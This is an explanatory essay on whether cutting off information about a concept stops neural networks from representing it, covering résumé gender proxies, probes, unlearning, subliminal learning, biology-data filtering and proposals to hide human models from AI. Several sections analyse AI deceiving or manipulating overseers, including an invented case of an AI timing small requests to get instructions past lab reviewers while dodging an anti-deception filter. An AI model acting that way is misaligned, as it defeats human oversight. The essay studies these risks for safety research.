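# Can restricting information flow stop a learned system from representing a concept?

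## What it means to represent a concept, and to cut off the information about it

Restricting information flow in a machine-learning system means designing or training the system so that information about a chosen concept cannot reach some part of it. A concept here is any property of the inputs or the world that people can name and label, such as a person's gender, a word's part of speech, or a body of knowledge like virology. Developers sometimes want a system that lacks a particular concept. A hiring program with no information about an applicant's gender cannot favour men for being men, and a language model that never learned virology is of little use to someone who wants to misuse that knowledge. Whether restricting information flow produces such a system depends partly on what it means to lack a concept.

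*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) describes a résumé-screening tool that Amazon was criticised for in 2018 because it reportedly disadvantaged women. The tool had learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men. Leaving gender out of its inputs did not remove the information about gender, because the tool could still distinguish men's résumés from women's by their wording (men more often wrote "executed" and "captured").

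### How a neural network holds information

The systems discussed here are neural networks, which do arithmetic using constants, called parameters, that are set by training rather than by a programmer. The arithmetic is arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the new list on. The numbers a network computes for a particular input are called activations. They change with every résumé, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

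Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. These lists are called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result to it. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless some layer cancels it. Later layers can therefore still receive that information when someone deletes a layer in between.

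Training runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output and computes a gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many times. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained network, usually with far fewer examples. In this kind of training, the data change the network only through gradients.

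### Decodable, used, or cheap to relearn

Someone who asserts that a hiring model represents gender may be making any of three claims, and each has its own test.

The weakest is that gender is decodable, meaning that some classifier can predict it from the model's activations better than chance. To test this, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, on activations labelled with the correct gender and measure how well it predicts gender in new cases. They usually keep the probe very simple, often linear, because, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains, an unrestricted probe makes the test trivial. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, even at random initialisation, before any training. So a powerful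 enough probe could in principle recover the whole résumé from an untrained network's activations and work out the gender by itself. Simple probes can mislead too, for instance by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task that gives words random labels. If a probe does as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones shows little about the concept.

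A stronger claim is that the model uses gender, meaning that changing its representation of gender changes what it does. Researchers can test this kind of claim by intervening on the activations, as Karvonen and Marks (2025) did for race in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models anonymised résumés that mentioned an alumni network, either of a historically Black college (Howard, Morehouse) or of a mostly White one (Georgetown, Emory), and the models' interview decisions shifted with the college. From a separate set of synthetic texts, they extracted directions in the activations that distinguished Black from White people. The bias shrank when they moved the résumé activations to the neutral midpoint along those directions. A college name also signals prestige and region, so Karvonen and Marks rely on this intervention as evidence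 that the models used race, because a direction fitted to race in unrelated texts would be unlikely to have removed an effect of prestige.

The remaining claim is about what the model could quickly learn. Researchers test this by fine-tuning a model that seems to lack the concept and measuring how much training it takes for its performance to return. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from earlier work by Łucki and colleagues. A model trained to forget hazardous biology correctly answered 29.9% of four-option questions on the subject, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on five samples, none of them from the material to be forgotten, raised its score to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%.

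In practice, probes and interventions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid, then tested it with probes and with an intervention that copied a single activation from the run on one image into the run on another. In the final layers, probes read the count from the tokens covering a shape with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those tokens did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying one shape's token from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two. This is one small model on synthetic pictures, and the copying used only 20 image pairs. But Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reached a compatible result when they removed linguistic properties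 from the activations of the language model BERT and measured the damage. How well a probe had read a property did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that a probe may have learned something merely correlated with the concept, such as word frequency instead of part of speech.

In the biology case, the model answered little better than chance, yet five samples restored nearly all of its former accuracy. But relearning isn't a conclusive test either, because fine-tuning can teach the very thing it is supposed to reveal. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on questions about some invented authors, its accuracy rose on questions about *other* invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before the test material was written, so it was picking up patterns the questions shared, not recovering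 earlier knowledge. Fast relearning is therefore informative only when compared with a baseline. The natural baseline is a model retrained from scratch without the material, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses to define successful forgetting. If the treated model relearns much faster than that one, it has kept some of the information.

### What a complete cut guarantees

Tests can only report what they failed to find. Information theory offers a proof of absence, under conditions.

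Mutual information, written I(C;X), is the number of bits that knowing X tells about the concept C. It equals H(C) − H(C|X), where H(C) is the uncertainty about C beforehand and H(C|X) the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. If X and C are independent, I(C;X) is zero. The data-processing inequality then concerns any chain in which C influences X and X influences Z. If C reaches Z only through X,

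I(C;Z) ≤ I(C;X).

No computation on X can add information about C that X did not contain. So if X contains no information about C, neither does Z, which means that no probe, however powerful, can decode the concept from Z and the system cannot use Z to get it. The same reasoning applies to training. If X is the training data and Z is the finished parameters, the parameters can contain no more information about a part of the world than the data did, apart from what the developers built in by hand.

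The hard part is the word "only". X must stand for everything that reaches Z, and that includes every proxy, a proxy being a variable correlated with the concept. Suppose half the applicants are women, so that C is a fair coin, and suppose the developers delete the gender field but leave in a field that agrees with gender 90% of the time. Once that field is known, the remaining uncertainty about gender is

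−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and the proxy carries the other 0.53 bits of the original one. Further proxies add up. Two of them, each right 90% of the time and erring independently, carry about 0.74 bits together, and three carry about 0.86.

Real résumés contain many proxies for gender. Parasurama and Sedoc matched 174,000 men's résumés with as many women's of similar experience, education and skills, and trained classifiers to guess the applicant's gender. They scored the classifiers by AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random man and a random woman in the right order (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A classifier using word counts scored 0.85 on the full text, and still scored 0.75 after they deleted names, words like "waitress", and hobbies. They then kept deleting the most predictive words, and a stronger classifier's score fell to 0.54 after 40,000 deletions.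 But they did not retrain that classifier after each round, and a retrained one might have found cues in the remaining text. The deletions also made a program worse at predicting which applicants got a callback once the gender score fell below about 0.7, because the proxies were partly made of content the employer wanted.

An editor may not recognise a proxy on sight, either. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from identical applicant profiles, varying only the name. They then removed the names and neutralised the gendered word endings. A word-count classifier still recovered the gender of the deleted name, with an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a formally neutral word for a specialist, which the models wrote more often for women. Predictions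 of ethnicity stayed close to chance, so this kind of leakage is not inevitable. Leininger and colleagues also point out that a recoverable gender does not prove a discriminatory decision. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, by Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), comes nearer to showing discrimination. The language models it tested inferred gender from anonymised résumés almost perfectly, chiefly from hobbies and activities, and also favoured some groups when choosing among equally qualified candidates. But Tan and colleagues had added hobbies chosen for being stereotypical, which makes the inference easier than it would be on ordinary applications.

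Developers can also cut off information inside a trained network and measure in bits how much still gets through. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) replaced part of the activations in image classifiers with random noise of matching mean and variance, using as much noise as possible while the classifier still labelled the picture correctly. Their method can overestimate the information that gets through but not underestimate it, so an estimate of zero bits for a region of the picture means that nothing from that region passed. This shows that the network can label the picture without that region, but Schulz and colleagues note that it may use the region again once the noise is removed.

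A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that transformers do not shed irrelevant details by themselves on the way from input to output, so someone has to remove the information deliberately. If every prompt produces distinct activations, then the activations determine the prompt and contain exactly as much information about any concept as the prompt did. In billions of comparisons across six language models, the team found no two prompts with the same activations, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact text from the activations at a single layer.

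### Information that a limited reader cannot extract

Mutual information ignores how hard the extraction is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense the messages are full of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, while to anyone with ordinary means they are noise. Xu and colleagues therefore define a quantity relative to a class V of permitted readers, a reader being any program that predicts C from X:

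I_V(X→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|X).

A reader's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. H_V(C|X) is the lowest average surprise that any reader in V can achieve given X, and H_V(C) is the lowest it can achieve without X. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. For a narrower class, usable information can be zero even when mutual information is not.

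For example, suppose two activations, a and b, are each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is whether they match. Together they determine the concept, so the mutual information between the pair and the concept is one bit. But logistic regression, a common linear probe, minimises its average log loss here by giving every case a probability of one half, so its usable information is zero. If a later layer multiplies a by b, the same kind of probe can recover the concept from the product.

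So the data-processing inequality fails for limited readers, because computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the computation creates no information and only makes existing information easier to extract. The résumé results also show that usable information depends on the reader. Parasurama and Sedoc got an AUC of 0.75 using word counts from the stripped text, while a neural language model that takes account of context reached 0.82 on the same text.

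This matters for every claim of removal that rests on a probe. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) does not require zero mutual information, only that a chosen class of predictors can extract almost no information about the concept. For linear predictors, this amounts to linear guardedness. That can be a sensible target, since encryption protects secrets on similar terms, but the layers downstream of a cut also extract information, and they are not linear.

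### Where to cut, and how a concept comes back

Developers can interrupt the flow at several places:

- in the training data, by withholding examples or labels that carry the concept;
- in a channel between two parts of a system, by narrowing what one part may pass to the other;
- in the activations of a trained network, by editing them so that the concept becomes unreadable;
- in the network's components, by deleting those that seem to carry the concept;
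- in the gradients, by controlling what training may write and where, as in gradient routing, which lets chosen data update only chosen parameters.

A concept can return after any of these cuts, in another place or another form, in three known ways. First, the network can infer it from proxies, as with *Fachkraft*. Second, existing later components sometimes compensate for part of a deletion during the same run, which researchers call self-repair. Third, a cut that holds in a frozen network can fail once training resumes, because training can rebuild the concept from any proxy that lowers the error.

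## The proposal to keep AI systems from modelling people

People are one of the broadest concepts that researchers have proposed withholding from an AI system. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged safety researchers to put more work into designs that do without human models, meaning learned models of human preferences, approval or behaviour. They ran no experiments, and most of the debate since has also been argument, but that debate contains the main general reasons for expecting a withheld concept to come back.

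### What ignorance of people would be good for

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and people review the plans. If the system has no model of people and a plan looks good to the reviewers, that is fair evidence that the plan is good, because the system could aim for their approval only by making a good plan. A system that models the reviewers can also produce plans that merely appeal to them.

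Suppose one plan in ten is good, and reviewers approve 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 plans, they approve 9 good ones and 9 bad ones, so an approved plan has an even chance of being good. If the system learns to make 90% of its bad plans look acceptable, reviewers approve 9 good plans and 81 bad ones, and the chance drops to one in ten. Kumar and Garrabrant explain the problem in terms of mutual information. If a system models people, its outputs share more information with the human judgement that audits them, so the audit is less independent. They concede that keeping a system ignorant of people wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because developers who reject bad plans and then rework the system also select for plans that fool them, though more weakly.

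Their other reasons mostly concern mistakes. If a programming error reverses a system's objective, it seems better for the original objective to have been solving puzzles than satisfying human preferences. A system with a good model of human psychology can also predict which loopholes people will overlook. And if it cares about human values, other parties can extort it by threatening those values. Kumar and Garrabrant also raise the possibility that a detailed enough model of a person could itself suffer, and that predicting goal-directed beings could produce goal-directed parts inside the system, though they think human models add only a little to this last risk.

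The proposal has major drawbacks. It isn't obvious what a system with no model of people would be useful for. Even if it had mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, someone would still have to translate human needs into tasks that make no reference to humans, and such specifications tend to leave out things people care about. Some jobs may require copying aspects of human thought. It is also hard to keep a system ignorant of people, because transport systems exist to carry them, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever composed it. Another objection is that the proposal gives up a safeguard, since people can hardly supervise how a system reasons without it learning about them.

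For these reasons, Kumar and Garrabrant don't present their case as decisive. They suggest that a system trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video. Developers train today's language models on human data.

### How the information gets back in

Paul Christiano considered a narrower use of the idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), for a system trained to answer questions with human answers as the standard. An honest policy, which reports the system's own conclusions about the world, would score well. So would a policy of giving the answer a human is predicted to give, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. The two policies give different answers when people are mistaken, and the instrumental policy may be easier to learn. If the system had no information about people,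 perhaps it could not predict their answers, and training would produce the honest policy.

Hiding all information about people blocks one route to the instrumental policy, because the system can't build a model of people for some other purpose and then reuse it to predict their answers. But hiding all of it is hard, because the system's environment contains things that people made, and these reveal something about how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A library catalogue, for example, shows how its makers divide up knowledge. The honest policy may be unable to use this information, so training may favour a policy somewhere between the honest and instrumental ones that can. Christiano thinks moderate leakage might be fine, but he would be uncomfortable relying on it.

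A system can also learn to model people without any prior knowledge of them. It has to learn to express its findings in human terms, and it learns this from the training answers. From enough answers, it can infer how people see the world and therefore what they would say. Hiding information elsewhere doesn't prevent this, because the developers supply the information in the answers. In terms of the data-processing inequality, the answers are part of X, and because people wrote them, they are not independent of what people are like.

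Christiano also worries more generally that the proposal's safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a learner that keeps improving. He likens this to "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by concealing how it works. He is more hopeful about making the training process too complex for the system to reason about by involving other AI systems in it, because that complexity can grow with the learner. This would be closer to hiding a cryptographic key than to hiding the encryption method. Still, hiding information defeats the specific arguments he had given earlier for why the instrumental policy is hard to avoid, and he might return to it if other approaches failed.

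### An adversary that already knows the answer

A commenter on the post suggested looking for designs in which a system forgets a fact X however often someone tells it. The reply describes this as a game in which the model computes some intermediate states, an adversary tries to extract X from them, and training adjusts the model until the adversary fails. Researchers use this method, called adversarial training, for concepts like gender. Because gender varies between résumés, an adversary that sees only the model's states must infer it from them, so its accuracy measures how much they reveal.

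General facts about people are the same in every example. A constant has no uncertainty, so the mutual information between these facts and the model's states is zero, even if the model represents them completely. To get a meaningful number, developers would have to repeat the whole training process many times in worlds where those facts differ, which they can't do.

The obvious substitute is to train the adversary to answer questions about people. But the adversary could then learn the answers itself and succeed without looking at the model's states, so its success would not be evidence about the model. Limiting the adversary's time or computing power makes this harder, but a model that has learned about people may then be able to hide that knowledge from the weaker adversary. The discussion doesn't specify what the adversary may already know, so the game has no clear meaning. The same problem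 arises for virology, because its facts, like those about human nature, don't vary from one input to the next.

### Rationing computation

Even if developers hid most observations of people, a powerful enough system might still infer a good deal from the rest, because computation can make implicit information usable. One proposal therefore limits what an agent may *compute* about people. The agent keeps a store, K, of its past results. Before it runs a new computation X, it must submit X to an overseer, a program at least as good at prediction as the agent itself. The overseer estimates how a particular person H would respond to various inputs, first from K alone and then from K with the result of X added. If the result would make these predictions much sharper, the overseer forbids the computation.

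The safety argument is by contradiction. If the agent could use K to predict H well enough to manipulate H, then the overseer could predict H at least as well from the same K. But the overseer has approved only results that left it uncertain about H, so the agent can't predict H that well either. The agent can still think about curing cancer without limit. Rewriting a forbidden computation wouldn't help the agent, because the overseer judges what the result reveals, not how the code looks.

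The scheme's inventor pointed out many problems with it. The most basic is that a plan useful to people must be one they would accept, so a search that finds one reveals something about what H would agree to. The overseer must either forbid the search or let information about people through. General tools pose a similar problem, since a fast way of inverting matrices may help with modelling people as well as with almost everything else. The overseer's refusals also leak information, because the agent can infer from each one that X has a bearing on H. As K grows, the overseer needs more time to read it, and with more time it may find that results it approved long ago were informative. And if the overseer can predict H perfectly from the start, no result will improve its predictions, so it will approve everything.

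The measure of uncertainty is also easy to get wrong. Suppose H answers yes or no, and gives reasons when the answer is no. The agent could become certain whether H will say yes or no while growing less certain about the reasons, so that its total uncertainty stayed the same. An overseer that tracked only the total would not notice that the agent could now predict the yes or no, which is what a manipulator most needs to know. Manipulation may not require a detailed model of a person anyway, since a simple learning algorithm with plenty of data on human behaviour might find out what works without one.

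### Getting round a blocked thought

Developers could also leave the information in place and train the system not to think certain thoughts. For example, training might give a system an internal filter that shuts down any reasoning about deceiving people. But if deceiving its operators would help with a task, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at discovering useful facts can discover this one, or find a plan that exploits it, without having the thoughts that the filter recognises.

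In an invented case that illustrates the argument, an AI system designs experiments and sends instructions to a biology lab, where operators review long instructions and often reject them. The developers have removed the rejections from the system's experience, but in the cases that remain, longer instructions still lead to longer delays. The system investigates the delays as it would any obstacle. It finds that they depend on length, novelty and something about the operators, and at that point the filter interrupts its reasoning. The system then uses a method that has worked on other hard problems. It translates the situation into an abstract network of points and weighted connections and searches that network by brute force. The solution it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first, which gets the instructions past the reviewers. The filter did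 not activate during the search because it had never had to recognise deception in an abstract network. Making it do so might damage the system's ability to play strategy games or route traffic.

The story is fanciful, but the argument depends only on the more general claim that developers can't block every useful combination of general-purpose methods without severely weakening the intelligence they were trying to build. In the story, the delays were a proxy for the operators' reviews, and analysing delays is an ordinary skill that no developer would want to remove. If the claim is right, success in training weak systems to avoid such thoughts is poor evidence that the same training would work on strong ones, which have more methods to combine.

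Critics have replied that the system in the story has a real goal of getting the experiments done, but only a reflex against deception. If it had an equally strong goal of being honest, they argue, it would apply the same ingenuity to checking its plans for subtle deceptions. A related suggestion is to check whole plans and also catch plans to look for loopholes, so that the system might still stumble on a loophole but wouldn't search for one. The check would have to recognise deception under any rewording, and it is unclear whether training can produce that. Sceptics add that a system can only have a stable goal of honesty if it already understands human intentions and its own situation well, and such a system may be dangerous before anyone has finished aligning it.

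Another response draws on an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause replication during the test and resume it afterwards. When he made the test harder to recognise, they began speeding up at random, so some still passed. The organisms had no deceptive thoughts that a filter could have caught. Ofria finally succeeded by monitoring replication in the main environment and eliminating organisms that sped up there. By analogy, the response argues, developers should aim directly at the outcome they care about, which is that people are not misled. It proposes doing this by learning to read and steer a system's goals.

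These replies may well be right about deception, but they all control what the system does with the concept rather than produce a system without it. A system that checks its own plans for deception has to represent deception, possibly in more detail than before.

### What good performance requires

The arguments so far rest on what seems plausible. Theorems by Jonathan Richens and his co-authors describe more exactly how much an agent must know about its world to perform well.

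*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision and receives a score, called the utility. The variables in the environment that affect the utility, directly or through other variables, are called its ancestors. An agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The paper's theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment, as in classification or diagnosis, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. It also assumes that the agent, when told what has changed, has low regret across a large set of changes to the environment, covering every variable. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has received a treatment with known effects.

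If the agent has zero regret under all these changes, then for almost all such environments, an observer who sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct which ancestors of the utility cause which, and with what probabilities. If the agent has a small regret δ, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents that act step by step. In their setting the environment has finitely many states, and action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent observes the state fully, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent must be able to pursue goals made up of as many as n successive subgoals, with a probability of success at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. An observer can then compute an estimate P̂ from the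 agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The observer makes the estimate by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: over the next 100 pulls, the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent bets on "more than k" when k is small and on "at most k" when k is large. It switches at around k = 30, and the observer infers the 30% from that switching point. By repeating this for every action and state, the observer can build a model of the whole environment without looking inside the agent.

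Real agents won't meet such strict assumptions, so Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumptions. Even so, the recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the full state, provided δ is below one half. Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach on its next step, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

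The theorems also don't establish what the agent does with the model. Being able to recover the model from the agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent plans with it. The theorems also don't describe how missing information could still reach the agent. They establish that an agent can't be competent in this wide sense while ignorant of its environment, so if developers did cut off all the information, the agent would perform badly. Richens and Everitt themselves point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, and that it then can't adapt to new conditions.

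### A single concept that the task may not need

Developers usually want a system to lack one concept, and the theorems often allow that. The 2024 reconstruction covers only the ancestors of the utility, meaning the variables that causally affect it. If the transport planner's score is the average journey time in a simulation, a reviewer's fondness for symmetrical maps doesn't affect the score, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the planner to learn it. If the score is instead the reviewer's rating, that fondness is an ancestor of the utility, and a planner that keeps earning high ratings as tastes change must encode it. This is a more exact version of Christiano's point about training on human answers.

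Even some ancestors of the utility need not be modelled. Richens and Everitt give an example in which the utility is the agent's decision plus a variable Y, and another variable, X, changes only how widely Y varies around zero. Changing X makes the outcome more or less predictable but never changes which decision is best, so nothing about X can be inferred from the agent's choices. Such cases require finely tuned environments, which is why the theorem holds for "almost all" environments rather than all.

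The 2025 theorem recovers the probability of every transition between states, which would leave less room, but it assumes competence at goals that can refer to any state. For example, a robot in an office building might have states that consist of its position and the colour of a passer-by's coat. If no goal mentions coats and coats don't affect the robot's movement, a robot that ignores them can be optimal at every goal it is given, and its behaviour will carry no information about coats. But if people in yellow coats are guards who block corridors, coat colour helps to predict where the robot can go, and a robot that ignores it will do worse.

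An agent can also satisfy the formula's assumptions without learning about rare events. For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.075 on a 50% transition and about 0.015 on a 1% transition. The second limit is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) finds something similar for agents that see only part of their environment. If two histories call for different predictions, an agent whose memory merges them will lose some bets that it could have won, so low average regret forces it to keep them apart. However, low regret constrains its bets only weakly when the outcome is close to a coin flip. Training may therefore fail to recover a concept that shifts the odds only slightly, because ignoring it adds too little regret. This fits the usual practice described in *An Introduction to World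 Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), where world models may represent different parts of the world depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

Whether hiding a concept from the agent's inputs helps depends on how the agent's goals are defined. Cifuentes shows that an optimal agent must know the transition probabilities if its goals refer to the true states, even when every state looks the same to it, but need not if its goals refer only to what it observes. So if a developer deletes a concept from the inputs but still scores the system by it, the system remains under pressure to recover the concept.

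All these arguments predict that a system will reconstruct a concept when representing it lowers the loss and the system can still infer it from proxies. Amazon's résumé tool met both conditions. Without proxies, the system can't reconstruct the concept, and it performs worse to the extent that the task depends on that concept. If representing the concept doesn't lower the loss, the arguments give no reason to expect training to rebuild it, though a probe might still find it as a by-product.

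## Withholding the concept from the training data

A developer who wants a model without knowledge of virology can leave virology out of the training data, so that training has no virology to encode in the parameters. This is the most complete way to restrict information, and a model trained this way is the standard for judging restrictions made inside a model. But data that never mention a concept may still contain a good deal of information about it.

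### Concepts that form without being shown

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 grid, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games, each given only as a list of squares in the order of play. The model never received a board, a rule or the colour of a disc, yet only about 0.01% of its predicted moves were illegal. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still only about 0.02% when Li and colleagues excluded every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, and then tested the model on a set that included such games.

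They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% when the same kind of probe read an untrained copy of the network. They also changed the activations until the probe read a different position. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal in the new position, so the model was using its internal board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that linear probes also succeed if the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, instead of "black" and "white". Someone who had tried only a linear probe with the original labels could have concluded that the network kept no good record of the board.

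The position determines which moves are legal, so the argument from usefulness predicts this result. In Shannon's sense, the board was never withheld, because the position can be worked out exactly from the moves and the rules. The game records already contained all the information about it, and training made that information usable.

Each Othello game reveals its own board, but in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) no single training example revealed the hidden fact. In one task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and Paris, which the training data identified only by a code number. One distance only places Paris somewhere on a circle around a known city, but several together determine its location. Afterwards, with none of the distances in the prompt, the models could often say which city the code number stood for,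 which country it was in and what people ate there. In other tasks, models trained on single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on input-output pairs could write down the function that connected them. The ability was unreliable, especially in the weaker model and for complicated structures.

A filter that judges documents one at a time would probably keep a sentence about the distance between two cities. But GPT-4 had learned about Paris before these experiments, so the fine-tuning attached a new name to a concept the model already had. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence than if a model had assembled an unfamiliar body of knowledge, such as virology, from scattered hints.

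### A preference that survives filtering

Filtering can fail to remove a trait even when a reader could find no connection between the remaining data and that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a language model favour owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% afterwards. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had begun training from different random parameters, which suggested that a shared initialisation was necessary.

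A short calculation shows why it would help. Suppose that teacher and student both start from parameters θ₀ and that acquiring the preference moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs on any set of inputs then change by roughly JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student now trains to match those outputs under squared error, its first gradient step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

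Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst perpendicular to it, whatever the inputs are about. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, and the changes that bring its outputs closer to the teacher's need not resemble Δ.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared initialisation strengthens the effect but isn't required. They used small models not trained as chatbots, mainly 160-million-parameter Pythia models, some of which share their initial parameters, the order of their training data, or both. They retrained two of these models because the published versions had the same initial parameters, though they were supposed to differ. Control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. When teacher and student came from the same model,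 97% of students had a stronger preference for the animal than any control student, and the median gain among these was 35 percentage points. When initialisation and data order both differed, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. This gain is small, but far more students beat the controls than chance would produce. The preference also passed between models of different sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo, a family with a different architecture and training corpus.

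In another test, Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a set of lists with an independent random draw, using the frequencies with which the teacher wrote each number. This destroyed any pattern in the order. The new lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. The frequency of a number can therefore act as a proxy for a preference for elephants, much as *Fachkraft* did for gender, and no reader of the lists would notice the proxy.

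None of this contradicts the data-processing inequality. A model with the preference generated the numbers, so they depended on the preference even after every mention of animals was deleted. Students can also learn from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next word, a common way of training small models. The filtered text is then not the main channel, and the teacher's probabilities for animal names can reach the student even when the text contains no animals. When Tang and colleagues excluded those names from the training signal, transfer fell sharply, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

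These experiments mostly concern mild preferences in small models. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that it damaged the student's general language ability. The students also already had the concept of a bear or an owl and learned only an attitude toward it. Subliminal learning is therefore a problem for developers who want to withhold a disposition while training on another model's output, but it is weaker evidence that a body of facts could be transferred the same way.

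### Filtering documents about dangerous biology

A corpus for training a large language model contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, so developers have to filter it by machine. A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it catches. If recall is low, documents containing the concept stay in the training data. Its precision is the share of the documents it catches that are unwanted, and if precision is low, the filter also removes useful text.

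In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted language models without the kind of biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They accepted that their filter would remove some harmless documents so that it would miss fewer dangerous ones. As a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, they used harmless expert-level questions from a test called WMDP-Bio. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on such topics. The filter then flagged every document in the training corpus that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the corpus. Harmless documents, such as advice on covering coughs, might also contain these terms, so a second stage passed the flagged documents to a classifier that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled examples. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

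The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the term search caught. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase on higher-quality text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and deleted 4.96% of documents there. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on each filtered version and on the unfiltered corpus, using 550 billion tokens for each model. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the one trained on unfiltered data on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

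A model without the relevant knowledge can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model assigns a probability to each answer separately, without seeing the other options. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a trained model's activations on unwanted topics.

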